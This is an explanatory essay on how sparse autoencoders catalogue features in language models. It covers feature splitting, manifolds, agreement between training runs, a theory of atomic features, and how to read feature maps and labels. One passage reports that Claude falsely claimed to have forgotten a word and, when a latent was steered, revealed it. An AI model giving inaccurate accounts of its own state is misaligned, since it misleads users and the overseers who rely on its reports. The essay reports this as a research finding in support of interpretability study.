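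So splitting would occur whether or not the model had a direction for "dog", and observing it does little to show whether the model has one. Researchers need other methods for that. Chanin and colleagues, for example, used a probe to detect the first letter of "short" in the activations even though the S latent was inactive.

The theory also predicts that splitting continues as long as the dictionary grows. If two latents are active on a token, a single latent that points straight at that activation can reconstruct it equally well for a smaller penalty, as with the blue square. With unlimited latents, the best dictionary has one for every activation in the data, though activations in the same direction from the SAE's fixed offset can share one.

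Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, none broke it on the kind of text the SAE was trained on, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For instance, a latent for French loan words was active on so much of the French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. This suggests that the divisions in a catalogue depend on the training text as well as on the model.

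Dorrell derived the condition only for ideal dictionary learning, which lacks the simple encoder of an ordinary SAE. A dictionary can also meet the condition without being optimal. The tests covered only pairs and small sets of latents.

### Many latents on one curve

Splitting could even stop a larger SAE from finding new features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines what happens when a feature varies along a curve or surface, such as the circle formed by the days of the week.

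Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to reconstruct any point on a circle of radius 1. A point halfway between up and right needs two latents at about 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Another latent pointing directly at that point would reduce the penalty to λ. Adding more latents puts one near every point on the circle, and in the researchers' experiments the loss could keep falling until dozens of latents covered a single circle.

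An SAE has a limited number of latents, so any that go to the circle are unavailable elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues write the total loss as

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of latents the SAE uses for it, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains. An ordinary feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. If all features were like this, an SAE with a million latents would find the million most common features, much as Templeton and colleagues' frequency threshold suggests.

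For a manifold, the loss may fall slowly with the number of latents $n$, as $n^{-\beta}$ with a small exponent $\beta$. If a manifold is present on every tenth token and $\beta$ = 0.05, adding one more latent after the first 1,000 lowers the total loss by about 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000^−1.05, or 3.5 millionths. A first latent for an ordinary feature that occurs once in a million tokens lowers it by at most 1 millionth. The SAE therefore reduces its loss more by adding another latent to the manifold than by adding one for the rare feature.

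In one of the researchers' simulations, the most common feature was a manifold of this kind and all the others were ordinary. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents represented that manifold.

They also worked out what happens if every feature is a manifold. Suppose the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows only as

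$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

where $N$ is the number of latents. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.05, ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found keeps pace with the number of latents.

Michaud and colleagues don't know which case applies to real SAEs, because nobody knows how common a model's features are or what shapes its manifolds have. When they trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, lower than any of their rough guesses for $\alpha$. But every point on these surfaces had the same strength, while a feature in a real model can be present weakly or strongly. When the researchers let the strength vary, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, which would be four for a circle. They think this is probably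 the best argument that real SAEs do not have the problem.

They also looked for signs of it in Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Latents crowded onto one manifold should point in almost the same direction as their neighbours, but very few latents in these SAEs did. In one SAE with about 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbour of each of these few was dead. An SAE for an image classifier did have a sizeable share of near-identical latents, though some of these could be plain duplicates. On this evidence, manifolds seem unlikely to take up most of the latents in the Gemma SAEs. Larger SAEs could still behave differently, since the theory predicts the problem gets worse as $N$ grows.

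### What a count of latents measures

Even with the model, the layer and the dictionary size fixed, the number of live latents depends on what researchers train the SAE to do. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Some had the usual goal of reproducing the layer's activations. Others had to preserve the model's final predictions when their output replaced the activations. A third group had to preserve the activations of later layers as well. The researchers then compared one SAE of each kind, chosen so that they harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts:

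| What the SAE had to reproduce | Live latents | Active per token | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 26,000 | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| The final predictions | 22,000 | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| The final predictions and later activations | 15,000 | 36.8 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE has the most live latents but preserves the model's predictions no better than the others. Its latents also lie closer to their nearest neighbours, which Braun and colleagues take as a sign of more splitting. They suggest that ordinary SAEs use some latents for patterns in the text that hardly matter to the model's output. The number of features in that layer cannot be both 26,000 and 15,000, and the smallest count is not necessarily correct.

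A count of latents therefore mostly measures how finely an SAE has divided the material it captured. The count depends on the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty, the training goal and the training text. The model may have more features than the SAE has latents, because the SAE may have missed many. It may also have fewer, because an SAE can use a hundred latents for the combinations of ten colours and ten shapes, which are only twenty features.

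This means nobody can convert Claude 3 Sonnet's 12 million live latents into a number of concepts. The earlier estimate that they might cover about 1% of a billion concepts assumed one concept per latent, but San Francisco alone has eleven latents. If such splitting is common, the true share is lower. How much lower depends on whether a neighbourhood of San Francisco counts as a separate concept.

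Bricken and colleagues thought that the "correct number of features" might matter less than it seems, since a small dictionary can serve as a summary of a larger one. Leask and colleagues likewise advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They tested how well the single best latent in each of their GPT-2 SAEs could classify texts, for instance by language or by whether a product review was positive. The effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. Larger dictionaries generally did worse in another test, in which they removed the latents for one concept and checked whether other concepts stayed intact.

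## Is there a fixed and finite set of features to map?

Counts of latents vary, and there may be no correct number of features. Anyone who refers to "all the features" of Claude 3 Sonnet, as Templeton and colleagues did with some misgivings, assumes that there is only one correct set, that it is finite, and that it is a property of the model rather than of the text and method used to extract it.

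Any of these assumptions could fail while the others hold. If a model represented hue along a continuous curve, the features would belong to the model, but there would be infinitely many of them. An SAE always has a finite list of latents, but a second SAE might have a different list. Two SAEs might also agree only because both picked up the same patterns in the text, and then their agreement would not be evidence about the model.

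### Building the same catalogue twice

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a model has one set of features and SAEs find it, changing the seed should make no difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one component of the sixth layer. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

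Latents have no natural order, so the researchers first paired them up. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They called a latent "shared" if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

Only 42% of the latents met this standard. With nine seeds, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. This share fell as seeds were added, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so further runs would probably keep producing latents that no other run had. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,072 latents, shared only 30% of them.

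Some of the latents without a counterpart were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. On average, latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions, but a single run would still miss some interpretable latents.

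How much two runs disagree depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, runs agreed less when the SAEs had more latents or more of them active at a time, and agreed more after longer training. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used the older design and fewer latents had found over 90% agreement. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet also used the older design, but the largest had about a thousand times as many latents as the Pythia SAEs. The older design would tend to increase agreement and the larger size to reduce it, so it is hard to guess how well a second run on Sonnet would have matched the first.

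Some of the disagreement may come from too little training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. At 50 million tokens, the reconstruction error was already close to that of the reference. Low error is therefore weak evidence that a catalogue's features would stay the same with more training data.

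More data would not always lead SAEs to learn the same features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the total amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it ends up with the same latents as one trained on all of it. The proof holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that all the best solutions contain the same features. If several dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, extra data does not determine which one training produces.

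### A different choice of axes

*Position* reports a more optimistic result, an agreement of 0.80 between runs for TopK SAEs on language model activations, and argues that researchers should prioritize consistency and measure it routinely. This figure is an average over matched latents, not the share that match closely, so it can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of the latents would still lack a close counterpart.

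The unmatched latents may matter less than one would expect from their number. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Those that don't recur have weaker effects and tend to respond to rare surface forms of words. They still lie in regions of activation space that recur, so different runs often seem to represent the same region with different axes.

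An example shows how this can happen. One SAE has four latents at right angles:

$$(1,0,0,0),\quad (0,1,0,0),\quad (0,0,1,0),\quad (0,0,0,1)$$

Another SAE has these four:

$$\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right),\quad \left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12\right),\quad \left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12\right),\quad \left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)$$

Both sets span the same four-dimensional space. But no latent in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any latent in the other, so by Paulo and Belrose's standard the two sets share no latents.

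This finding weakens the case against a fixed set but doesn't remove it. In these regions, the subspace stays the same from run to run, but the individual directions that a catalogue would list do not. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that pooling the latents that recur in many runs, then training briefly on the result, produces a more reproducible catalogue with no loss in reconstruction. However, a latent could recur because of a bias that all the runs share.

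### Latents from a model that has learned nothing

The runs share the same text, among other things. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, but different tokens still produce different activations in it, so its activations retain some patterns from the text. If an SAE finds latents in these activations that are as readable as those from a trained model, readability cannot show that the trained model has learned the matching concepts.

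In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and random versions of Pythia 410M across many layers. The automated scores for descriptions of latents did not distinguish the two.

The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still cites it under that title. The later title makes a narrower claim about the scores and leaves open whether the latents themselves are equally good.

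Other researchers replied that the scores were the problem. Many latents from a random model respond to a single token, and "active on this token" is about the easiest description to use for predicting when a latent is active. The critics noted that all the random-model latents shown in the paper's appendix were of this kind, and they expected a careful reader to find a trained model's latents much better.

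Bricken and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023, by training a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights. Many latents responded to single tokens such as "span" and "file". Others activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers found no interpretations of them that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

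I think the critics are right that this result does not show that a trained model's latents are only patterns in the text. It does weaken one argument for the latents, which is that Anthropic's automated scores were better for them than for neurons. Those scores cannot by themselves show that Claude 3 Sonnet uses the concepts in the latents' descriptions. Steering gives better evidence, as it did for the latent for functions that add numbers, but Anthropic's researchers steered only a few latents.

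### How many directions make a circle?

The assumption that the set is finite runs into trouble when a feature varies continuously. The days of the week, which lie on a circle in some models, are at least seven separate points. Hue has no such natural divisions. To cover a circle of hues with straight directions, one has to decide how far a hue may lie from the nearest direction. If every point must have a cosine similarity of at least $s$ with some direction, the number of evenly spaced directions has to satisfy

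$$n \;\ge\; \frac{180^\circ}{\arccos s}$$

| Similarity required | Directions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 23 |
| 0.999 | 71 |

None of these answers is more correct than the others, and the number grows without limit as the requirement approaches 1. On this account, the model has no fixed number of hue features, because the count depends on the requirement chosen.

Continuous features could also lead different training runs to produce different latents, because nothing determines where on the circle an SAE's first latent falls. Paulo and Belrose mention that if a model has features that are not straight directions, SAEs with different seeds might approximate them differently.

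Two runs could also appear to match when their latents differ. Suppose each run puts eight latents around the circle, with the second set rotated by 22.5°. Every latent then has a counterpart with a similarity of 0.92, well above the usual threshold of 0.7, although both sets of positions are arbitrary. A high match rate at 0.7 is therefore compatible with a continuum.

How much this matters in practice depends on how common continuous features are. Michaud and colleagues found few signs of latents clustering along curves in Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but even a few continuous features would mean that a complete list has no definite length.

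### The case for atomic features

The strongest argument that a fixed set does exist appeared in October 2026. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take the linear representation hypothesis as an exact postulate and work out what follows from it. They write the activations on input $x$ as

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M = A\,z(x)$$

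Each $a_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is never negative. There are $M$ features in total, and at most $K$ of them are present in any one input. The directions must also satisfy

$$\|A v\| \;\ge\; \gamma\,\|v\| \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries}$$

with some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The difference between two descriptions with $K$ features each has at most $2K$ non-zero entries, so this condition ensures that two different descriptions never produce the same activations. The earlier example of red, green and blue at 120° fails it for $K = 2$, because equal amounts of all three colours cancel out.

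The postulate is stronger than the usual hypothesis. The earlier formula had an "approximately equal" sign, but this one does not allow for noise or anything other than a sparse sum of directions.

#### Why the set would be unique

From this postulate, Peng and colleagues derive a uniqueness theorem. It concerns any rival dictionary, $B$, that has $m$ features, uses at most $k$ of them per input, meets the same kind of condition on its directions, and describes the same activations exactly, so that $f(x) = B\,u(x)$ for every $x$. The theorem also assumes that every combination of $K$ features occurs in enough different proportions. Then $B$ must be identical to $A$, apart from the order of its entries, if any of the following holds:

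- $m = M$ and $k = K$
- $k < K$
- $m < M$ and $k < 2K$

So no other exact dictionary can use fewer features per input, and one with a shorter list of features must use at least twice as many for some inputs. For example, if a model had a million features with up to 100 present at a time, an exact dictionary of 999,999 features would sometimes need 200 or more.

The proof is based on which entries of $B$ are needed to rebuild each feature in $A$. If $B$ uses fewer than $2K$ entries at a time, every group of features in $A$ needs at least as many entries of $B$ as there are features in the group. By a result from graph theory, each feature in $A$ can then be matched with a different entry in $B$, so $B$ cannot be shorter than $A$.

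The researchers explain the idea with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who always saw a tree beside a pavement might coin one word for the pair. This saves a word until they see a tree on its own and have to say "pavement-tree without the pavement". Once there are enough different scenes to describe, separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient.

The theorem does not rule out other feature sets that have more than $M$ features and use at least $K$ of them per input, so the atomic set is unique only among economical descriptions. The finite total is also an assumption, since $M$ is already in the postulate. Peng and colleagues say that the theorem does not prove that atomic features exist, and that one could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the hypothesis. They verified their theoretical results in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so the main uncertainty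 is whether real models satisfy the assumptions.

#### The recovery principle

If atomic features exist, it is puzzling that SAEs keep finding different latents. The researchers answer that SAEs are too small to hold every feature, and that a small SAE recovers the features most common in its training text. As SAEs grow, they also recover progressively less common features. The researchers call this the recovery principle.

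More precisely, let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which feature $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features after the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \;\ge\; C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The theorem needs several conditions. The SAE has to use the right number of active latents, $K$. Any two features must sometimes occur apart, because no method could separate two features that always appear together in the text. And the strengths of the features in an input must be able to take any combination of values.

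This principle would explain why Templeton and colleagues found that an element or city had a latent only if it was common enough. But the guarantee is weak. If the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the number of features certain to be recovered grows as

$$m^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, making the dictionary 100 times as large multiplies the number of features it is guaranteed to recover by only 10. With $\alpha = 1.1$, making it 1,000 times as large less than doubles that number. Under Zipf's law, which Templeton and colleagues suggested as an explanation for their threshold, $\alpha$ is 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, and the researchers expect that someone can prove a stronger version.

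### Three tests of the atomic theory

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one called Nemotron. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, mainly so that computers can compare texts. The researchers used about 90 million texts and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

#### Do latents survive in larger catalogues?

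If small SAEs recover the most common features, larger SAEs should contain them too. The researchers checked whether each latent had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had one in all five larger SAEs.

The result is less uniform at other sizes. The second column of figures comes from a separate check, in which the researchers repeated some of the Gemini runs with another seed:

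| Dictionary size | Gemini latents matched in every larger size | Gemini latents matched with another seed | Nemotron latents matched in every larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% (303) | 91.8% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% (2,974) | 87.0% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% (15,881) | 54.5% | 38.9% |

The number of surviving latents keeps growing, as the theory predicts. The survival rate falls at 32,768, even though those latents had to match in only two larger SAEs. Agreement between seeds also falls, so the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found occurs here too. Peng and colleagues used a looser standard than Paulo and Belrose, counting a match when the decoder directions alone were similar.

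More common latents were more likely to survive. If we pick one surviving and one non-surviving latent at random from the 32,768 in each SAE, the surviving one is more common about 80% of the time for Gemini and 90% for Nemotron. This would be expected if SAEs recover common features first, but also if training settles faster on patterns that occur more often.

#### Do different texts give the same latents?

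The researchers also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from datasets that use Wikipedia and one built from datasets that don't. When they compared SAEs trained on two different collections, between 26% and 59% of latents had a counterpart. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most. The median share of its directions with a counterpart was 1%, and the maximum was 15%.

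This is good evidence against the view that the training text alone determines the catalogue. But the baseline is easy to beat, because principal components depend heavily on the data. An SAE trained on an embedding model with random weights would be a harder baseline to beat.

The researchers also made a stricter count, which included a pair of latents only if neither had any other partner above 0.7. This helps with the problem of continua, because latents spread finely around a circle would each have several close partners in the other catalogue and so would be excluded. The range hardly changed, to between 25% and 57%. Most of the matches were therefore between isolated directions, as one would expect from separate features.

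They also compared the two models. Of the 131,072 latents in each model's largest SAE, about 11,000 closely tracked the activity of a latent for the other model, with a correlation of at least 0.7. These included latents for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. This is only about 8 per cent, but the models have different designs and numbers of dimensions. Both SAEs used the same texts, so the overlap may reflect the texts as much as the models.

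#### Do general features come back?

The most surprising prediction is that when a general latent splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE, it should return once the SAE has room for both. On this theory, the narrow latents in medium-sized SAEs are "molecules" that combine a general atom with a specific one. Chanin and colleagues' latent for words starting with S would have missed "short" because the SAE had limited room.

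The researchers tested this with word beginnings, cities and species. At every level of these hierarchies, the best latents matched their categories most closely in one of the two largest SAEs. For words starting with "a", they followed the best latent through several sizes of SAE for Gemini. The table gives the share of words in each group on which it was active:

| Dictionary size | Words in "ab-" | Words in "ap-" | Words in "as-" |
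|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general latent seems to vanish in the middle row and then return, but the larger dictionary may not be what brought it back. The researchers had allowed 32 active latents per text in the two smaller SAEs and 128 in the largest, and the dip disappeared when they allowed 128 in all three. They concluded that splitting may mostly result from allowing too few active latents. This fits the theory, which requires the right $K$.

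### What the tests leave open

Both models in these tests produce one list of numbers for a whole text. Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream has a list for every token and carries information that later layers will process, so it may behave differently. Peng and colleagues call residual streams a natural next step.

The assumption that every activation is exactly a sum of a few directions also looks doubtful for language models. If it were true, a large enough dictionary with the right number of active latents should reproduce the activations almost perfectly. But when OpenAI's researchers enlarged their SAEs for GPT-4, the error seemed to level off well above zero. The remaining error might still come from allowing too few active latents, since it fell when the researchers allowed more.

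About 30% of latents did not match at size 4,096, and more than half did not at 32,768. According to the theory, many of these are molecules that will break up in larger SAEs. In one of the Gemini SAEs, for example, a single latent responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, while the largest SAE had a separate latent for each. But the researchers used the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, and a still larger SAE might divide those too.

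Peng and colleagues also have a reply to the problem of continua. They argue that ordinary features can trace out a curve if their strengths rise and fall together. Three features at right angles are enough for a circle. Let their strengths at angle $\theta$ be

$$1+\cos\theta, \qquad 1+\cos(\theta-120^\circ), \qquad 1+\cos(\theta+120^\circ)$$

As $\theta$ goes from 0° to 360°, the activations follow a circle with a radius of about 1.22. Under this description, the model has three features, no matter how finely the circle is divided. The researchers report that small sets of latents could reproduce such curves for dates and colours.

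This shows that a curve in the activations does not rule out a finite set of features. But the recovery principle assumes that the strengths of features can vary in every combination, and here all three depend on one angle. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an SAE would find these three features rather than a dozen points on the circle. Researchers also can't tell from the shape of the activations whether the model uses three strengths or one angle. They would have to look at what later layers do with the activations.

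Finally, none of the tests estimates $M$. They compare SAEs with one another, and a new SAE can match an old one whether the model has a million features or a trillion. Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't establish how much of a model any catalogue covers.

### What a theory of meaning needs from features

Philosophers have a related dispute about how words get their meaning. According to holism, a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words, not from basic parts. Language models seem to fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together. The discovery of features suggests a different view, in which "king" would be a combination of features such as "royal" and "masculine". Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that the discovery doesn't refute holism, provided that the features are countable.

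He first denies that features are basic units of meaning. He thinks it proves little that SAEs can rebuild activations by adding latents together. One could print every English word on paper, cut the paper into columns, and rebuild the words from a stock of columns, but no column would be part of a word's meaning. In a random sample of latents from Gemma, he also found some that respond to roofs, air conditioning and a programming keyword, which are far too specific to be the building blocks of other meanings. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, one of the four main latents responded to forms of "grow", which left little for the others to add.

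Grindrod therefore treats features as items alongside words. Meaning then consists of a network in which words and features connect more strongly to items with similar meanings. But features are directions in a continuous space, and between any two directions there is a third, so there might be infinitely many features. He finds it hard to see how a network could represent them all. He responds by appealing to the intuition that nobody expects to find a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, and concludes that the space of meanings must be at least partly discrete.

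This argument works well for people and kitchen ingredients but less well for qualities that come in degrees. Orange, for example, is halfway between red and yellow and is a meaningful category. Grindrod concedes that some meanings, such as what counts as tall in a given context, seem continuous. Human intuitions about meaning may also mislead us about a model's features, since a model may categorize things differently.

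His argument depends on much weaker assumptions about features than a claim to have mapped them does. Holism requires features to be separate items, but two catalogues with different entries could still describe the same network of meanings, just as two embedding spaces can. Having infinitely many separate features would not necessarily undermine holism either, because mathematicians work with infinite networks. But a claim to have mapped a given share of a model requires a finite total number of features.

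Holism and the atomic theory could both be correct. The atoms that Peng and colleagues describe include both "food" and "hash browns", and both "music" and "John Coltrane". If "hash browns" is an atom, then atoms are not a small set of basic meanings from which a model composes the rest.

### What would settle the dispute

Several experiments could favour one side or the other, and most would need only methods that researchers already have:

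| Experiment | Result that favours a fixed set | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Train ever larger SAEs with several seeds, plenty of data and a well-chosen number of active latents | Agreement between seeds stays high as the SAEs grow | Agreement keeps falling, as it did between 4,096 and 32,768 latents |
| Repeat the tests of the atomic theory on residual streams | Most latents survive in larger SAEs there too | Survival is specific to embedding models |
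| Run the same texts through a copy of the model with random weights | Far fewer latents match across sizes and texts | Just as many match |
| Raise the similarity required for a match from 0.7 to 0.95 | Most matches remain | Matches thin out steadily, as they would along a continuum |
| Move the activations gradually from one latent's direction to a neighbour's | The model's output switches at some point | The output passes through meaningful intermediate stages |

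The answer could also differ between kinds of features. A model might have a definite feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that every sufficiently large SAE finds, a continuous range for hue, and a region of rare word forms where no choice of axes is better than another. A catalogue could then correctly include the bridge feature even though no complete list of features existed.

Whether the number of features is finite will probably be the last question researchers settle, because a long list of rare features and an endless one would look the same in any SAE they can afford to train. The best available evidence for a finite number would be a series of larger and larger SAEs in which the added latents stayed dead or duplicated existing ones while the error fell almost to zero. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had many dead latents, but their error was still large, so the dead latents are not evidence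 of a finite number.

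## What do the labels and distances on a feature map tell a reader?

Even if no complete list of features exists, a partial catalogue could still be a good guide to the features it includes. Nobody can read 12 million entries one by one, so Anthropic published an interactive picture that shows latents as labelled dots, with related ones close together. Because it looks like a map, people will trust the labels and judge relationships by distance, but both habits need some care.

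### Measuring the distance between two latents

Templeton and colleagues measured closeness by the cosine similarity between the latents' decoder directions:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the two lengths leaves a value that depends only on the angle. Suppose a model had just three dimensions, and three of its latents had these directions:

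- Golden Gate Bridge: (4, 3, 0)
- Alcatraz: (3, 4, 0)
- vaccines: (0, 3, 4)

Each direction has length 5. For the bridge and Alcatraz, the products add up to 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16°. For the bridge and vaccines, the similarity is 9/25 = 0.36, an angle of about 69°.

In a real model, a similarity of 0.36 would be a sign that two directions are related. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.01 of zero, because its typical size is one over the square root of the number of dimensions.

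### Three neighbourhoods

Near the bridge latent, the researchers found latents for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and nearby Solano County were further away. Latents for tourist attractions in other parts of the world, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were further away still.

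The kind of relationship changes with distance. Alcatraz is related to the Golden Gate Bridge by location, and Skye only because tourists visit both. Cosine similarity combines all such relationships into one number, so a reader can't tell from it in what way two latents are alike.

The second neighbourhood surrounds a latent for immunology. One group of latents there concerns people with weakened immune systems. In one direction from that group, the topics change to particular diseases such as colds and flu, then to immune responses, then to the organs involved. In another direction, they change to microscopic parts of the immune system and then to techniques such as vaccination. A group for immunity in the legal and social sense is well apart from all of these.

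The third surrounds a latent for inner conflict. It has no such clear groups, though its areas still have different themes. Latents for balancing trade-offs lie near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, while those for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are some distance away.

Templeton and colleagues concluded that the distance between directions roughly matches how related the concepts are. The three examples support this, but the researchers chose the central latents and interpreted the nearby latents while looking at their labels. A stricter test would have people rate how related pairs of latents are without knowing the distances. The number of dots in an area is a poor measure of how much the model knows about a topic, since a larger SAE can split one latent into many, as happened with San Francisco.

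### Thousands of dimensions on a flat page

The picture adds a further approximation. Anthropic drew it with UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), a method for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in the full space, then arranges the points on the page by pulling linked points together and pushing the others apart.

Two latents that are close in the full space usually stay close on the map. Larger distances are much less reliable. A gap between two groups may look wider or narrower than it is in the full space, and a tight group may look loose. The horizontal and vertical axes have no meaning of their own, and the layout can change with the settings or the random starting positions.

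A flat map inevitably distorts some of the distances between latents. Four latents at right angles to one another are all equally far apart in the full space, but no four points on a flat page can be. If they are drawn at the corners of a square, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides, so two pairs look less related than the other four. The distortion is far worse in real catalogues, which have millions of latents in thousands of dimensions.

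The gap between medical and legal immunity might therefore be partly a product of the layout, and readers should check the cosine similarities before relying on that gap.

### Neighbours do not cause one another

Closeness between two latents is reasonable evidence that they have related meanings and, to some extent, related effects. If the bridge and Alcatraz latents have a cosine similarity of 0.96, adding 10 units along the bridge direction also adds 9.6 along the Alcatraz direction, so a later layer that responds to one will usually respond to the other.

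A short distance between two latents is not evidence that one activates the other. All the latents in Anthropic's catalogue describe the same middle layer, and information in a transformer flows from earlier layers to later ones, so one latent cannot influence another while the model processes a text. If two neighbours are active together, the cause must be in earlier layers, in the text, or in the overlap between their directions.

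Distances on the map also may not show what a latent is involved in. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do while the word is still in its input. Claude claimed that it had forgotten, and the inner-conflict latent was active just before this answer. When the researchers set that latent to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. A latent for openness and honesty had a similar effect. A reader could not have predicted this from the inner-conflict latent's position near trade-offs and guilt. The researchers found it by checking which latents were active on that prompt and then changing one.

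### Scoring a label from 0 to 3

The labels come mostly from passages that activate a latent strongly. To check how well they fit other passages, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, using this scale:

| Score | How the label relates to the text that activated the latent |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the activating text |
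| 2 | Loosely related to the activating text, or related to what surrounds it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating text |

The four latents were for the bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For all four, strong activations fitted the label very well, and the scores fell as the activations weakened. The transit latent responded strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, but its weak activations included mechanical instructions about which holes to use for particular parts.

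Templeton and colleagues offered several explanations. The model might use weak activity to represent low confidence or a loose connection to the concept. The SAE might have separated the features imperfectly, or other features might interfere because their directions are not quite perpendicular. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only on less typical text. It would need replacing in that case, but not if weak activity means low confidence.

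### Is it really a Golden Gate Bridge latent?

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online commentary, objects to naming latents after the examples that activate them most strongly. The critic estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that the bridge label fits less than 10% of the latent's activations. Claude 3 Opus had judged the label irrelevant to a typical token on which the latent is active. The critic compared the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", a name that fits only extreme cases.

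The estimate is rough, but the general point is sound. How serious it is depends on whether one counts activations or weighs them by strength. Here is an invented example with 1,000 activations:

| | Number | Average strength (share of maximum) | Label fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak activations | 900 | 5% | 10% |
| Strong activations | 100 | 70% | 95% |

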